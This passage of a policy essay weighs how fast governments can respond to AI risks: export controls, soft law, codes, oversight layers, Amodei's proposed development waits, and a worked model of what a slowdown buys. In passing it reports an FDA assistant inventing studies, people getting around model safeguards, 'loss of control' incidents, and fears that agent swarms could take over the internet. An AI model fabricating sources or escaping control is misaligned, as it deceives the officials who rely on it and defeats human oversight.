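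Governments can also decide faster if a legislature has already given an agency the power to act. In June 2026, the US government used its existing export control powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after officials found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika.

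The June restrictions were also crude. They applied to all foreign citizens, including employees of American AI companies, and the European Commission warned against discriminating between partners. An export control can keep a model from foreigners, but it can't protect American users from the fault or require a developer to repair it. In Ashby's terms, the government could respond quickly but didn't have enough different responses.

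Enow's *The 30-Day problem* suggests standing expert bodies that make technical decisions quickly within limits set by elected representatives, subject to audit and review. The EU has done something similar by letting the Commission change the AI Act's compute threshold. American agencies have less room to make such changes. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to delegate such powers explicitly.

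Soft law needs no delegation, and governments and companies can revise it easily. The main doubt is whether companies will follow it. Marchant's review for the Carnegie Council found that soft law worked better when it had credible indirect enforcement and people saw it as legitimate. For example, scientists who want to publish stem-cell research in a leading journal have to show they followed the agreed standards. Insurers can also enforce guidelines indirectly by refusing to cover companies that ignore them.

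The White House accord has had at least some effect. OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the incidents, and California had just sued it over what the state called 80 cases of "loss of control". Marchant warned in 2021 that soft law would be hardest to sustain when it reduced companies' profits, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge supports that warning.

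### Codes, automated checks and AI for officials

A code of practice is meant to shorten the implementation delay by specifying what a general law requires of companies. But the EU's code for general-purpose models came out more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025, which left companies about three weeks to prepare instead of three months. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law, so the Commission has to examine its compliance case by case.

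Automated checks could save time whenever a developer updates a model. In 2024 researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow published COMPL-AI, which translates parts of the AI Act into tests that a computer can run. They tried it on 12 language models and found weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness. Regulators can repeat such tests within hours or days, but only for what a test can measure. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, also saves time. Several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so they don't each have to build their own.

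Officials have also begun to use AI in their own work. The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In its first live trial, in 2025, it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation, and the government reported that its results were nearly identical to those of officials. But some staff at the US Food and Drug Administration told CNN in 2025 that the agency's assistant, Elsa, had invented studies, so they had to check its output.

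Neither tool has been shown to bring a whole regulation into force sooner. Most of the delay to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came from negotiations and built-in waiting periods, not from reading documents. AI can help officials with paperwork and inspections, but it can't secure the votes needed to pass a law or remove a waiting period that lawmakers chose.

Liu proposes funds for workers who lose income, which would start paying automatically when agreed indicators cross a threshold. Governments would have to create the funds and choose the indicators beforehand, as they do with unemployment insurance. The proposal would cut the delay before help arrives, though no government has tested it for AI.

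### Whether faster procedures weaken oversight

Some people fear that governments can act faster only by consulting fewer people and checking less. Enow, a student of public policy at Oxford, discusses the Pentagon's January 2026 order to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their release. China can introduce AI without a parliamentary debate or judicial review, but Enow argues that it also makes mistakes that nobody can challenge. Her example is COVID-19 tracking software, whose false positives confined people who should have been free to move. She concludes that democracies can act faster without giving up oversight.

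Her examples illustrate this conclusion but don't prove it. Consultation takes time, and someone who had no say in a rule has less reason to accept it. This also matters in practice, since Marchant found that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate. Acting quickly sacrifices less legitimacy if the deliberation happens beforehand. A parliament can spend a year debating when an agency may suspend a model, and the agency can then act within a day. The suspension can lapse after a few weeks unless a court or parliament confirms it. This approach works poorly for dangers that nobody foresaw during the debate.

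*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues, by contrast, that additional oversight can slow action and weaken control. As an organisation adds committees, audits and reporting duties, it spreads authority among more people, and each may wait for another to decide. Some of the new bodies have no power to change anything. The organisation may also depend on an outside supplier for the AI system it is supposed to control.

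Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. Events in 2026 provide some evidence for it. When American agencies insisted on testing models before AISI did, their check became a reason to delay AISI's. But the Medicare breach suggests otherwise, since OpenAI was slow to warn Australia even though it had no outside reporting duty. An extra layer is most likely to help if it has one clear task and a deadline, and can work at the same time as the others.

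### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had mostly sought policies that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as transparency laws, and that these were not enough. In a September essay, he argued that companies must also improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

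In the essay, Amodei asks every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed a six-month pause, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. Today's models show much more of it. He believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

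*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI can help build its successors and tie progress in capabilities to progress in safeguards. InfoCom reports that the risk assessments would cover internal training and use, and that authorities could block a model's training or deployment in some circumstances.

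The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After a new, more capable model is developed, 60 to 90 days would have to pass before anyone could use it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor. But it would work more like the reactor's delayed neutrons, because it would lengthen every generation of models instead of reacting to a particular rise in capabilities. Anthropic is starting with a wait of only 14 days and exempts safety research.

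### China, competitors and motives

Competition with China is the hardest practical objection to slowing down. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If the Americans alone slowed down, the year or two of delay he wants would use up their whole lead. He would therefore block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft.

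These measures might preserve the lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant. A mutual slowdown would avoid the problem of falling behind, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too. It also argues that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would cost developers very little. That is a good argument for audits and reports, but a 90-day wait is a much larger burden.

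Each side would also have to verify that the other was complying. Embedded evaluators could check what American companies do with their models, but China is unlikely to admit foreign evaluators to its laboratories, and the United States is unlikely to admit Chinese ones. Governments might instead monitor where advanced chips are, which would show how much computing power a country has but not what it is training. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, expected research to continue while companies withheld new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That kind of slowdown would reduce misuse but not accidents inside the companies. It would also lengthen the information delay, because outsiders would see fewer of the newest models.

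Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to develop their products more slowly, a court may treat them as a cartel, so Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Mondaq. He warned that this could be "moat digging", in which established companies use regulation to keep out smaller ones. If a law set the same waiting period for everyone, companies would not need to negotiate one among themselves, but they could still influence how Congress wrote the law.

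Amodei's motives have drawn criticism as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries more that Amodei says little about how to restrain the officials who would control the limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait and training delay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to cost the company much.

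A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good for everyone else. A fair test is whether the rule would also restrict that company. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself, which suggests that the proposal is not only a way to burden rivals.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the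 world would lose the technology's benefits. A slower pace would only postpone the danger if he is wrong that developers can make such systems safe.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto), and has called warnings about AI a hoax (Mondaq). His administration has nevertheless restricted exports of particular models and wanted to test new ones before Britain did. It seems to oppose a general limit on speed more than it opposes government intervention. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

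### What a slowdown buys

A slowdown increases *H*, the time from capability to harm. If it adds *s*, a response prevents the harm when

*I* + *D* + *M* < *H* + *s*.

Anthropic's six-week postponement delays one model, and whatever follows from it, but doesn't change how fast capabilities grow afterwards. A compulsory wait in every generation of models slows that growth.

If each generation of AI takes six months to build and is four times as capable as the last, the doubling time is three months by Ord's formula. The table shows how a wait would change the doubling time if all work on the next generation stopped during the wait.

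| Wait in each generation | Generation time | Doubling time | Growth during a one-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 16 times |
| 14 days | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | 13 times |
| 60 days | 8.0 months | 4.0 months | 8 times |
| 90 days | 9.0 months | 4.5 months | 6 times |

The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A 14-day wait would make little difference. A 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time by about half. That would substantially help an institution that needs a year to respond, but the institution would still face a sixfold increase before its response took effect.

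Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. Suppose the company in the voice-imitation example holds the finished model back for another 13 weeks, or about 90 days. If nobody tests the model in that time, everything happens 13 weeks later and the banks' customers are exposed for just as long. If the regulator learns of the ability from a test by week 4, and the regulator and banks then take as long as before to respond, customers are exposed for much less time.

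| Measure | First thefts | Last bank changes its check | Weeks of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 9 | Week 53 | 44 |
| 13-week hold only | Week 22 | Week 66 | 44 |
| Early test only | Week 9 | Week 41 | 32 |
| Early test and hold | Week 22 | Week 41 | 19 |

The hold alone does not shorten the exposure, but it saves another 13 weeks when the regulator has an early warning. To prevent every theft, the regulator and the banks would also have to cut 19 weeks from the 37 they need to decide and to change their checks.

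The same reasoning applies to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Australia could pass its planned reporting law in that time, and Britain could give AISI a legal right to test models. But two extra years would not be nearly enough for another law like the EU's rules on high-risk uses, which will have taken almost eight. Legislatures may also treat a slowdown as a reason to wait. It would be more useful if governments decided beforehand which tests, powers and staff to have in place by the time it ended.
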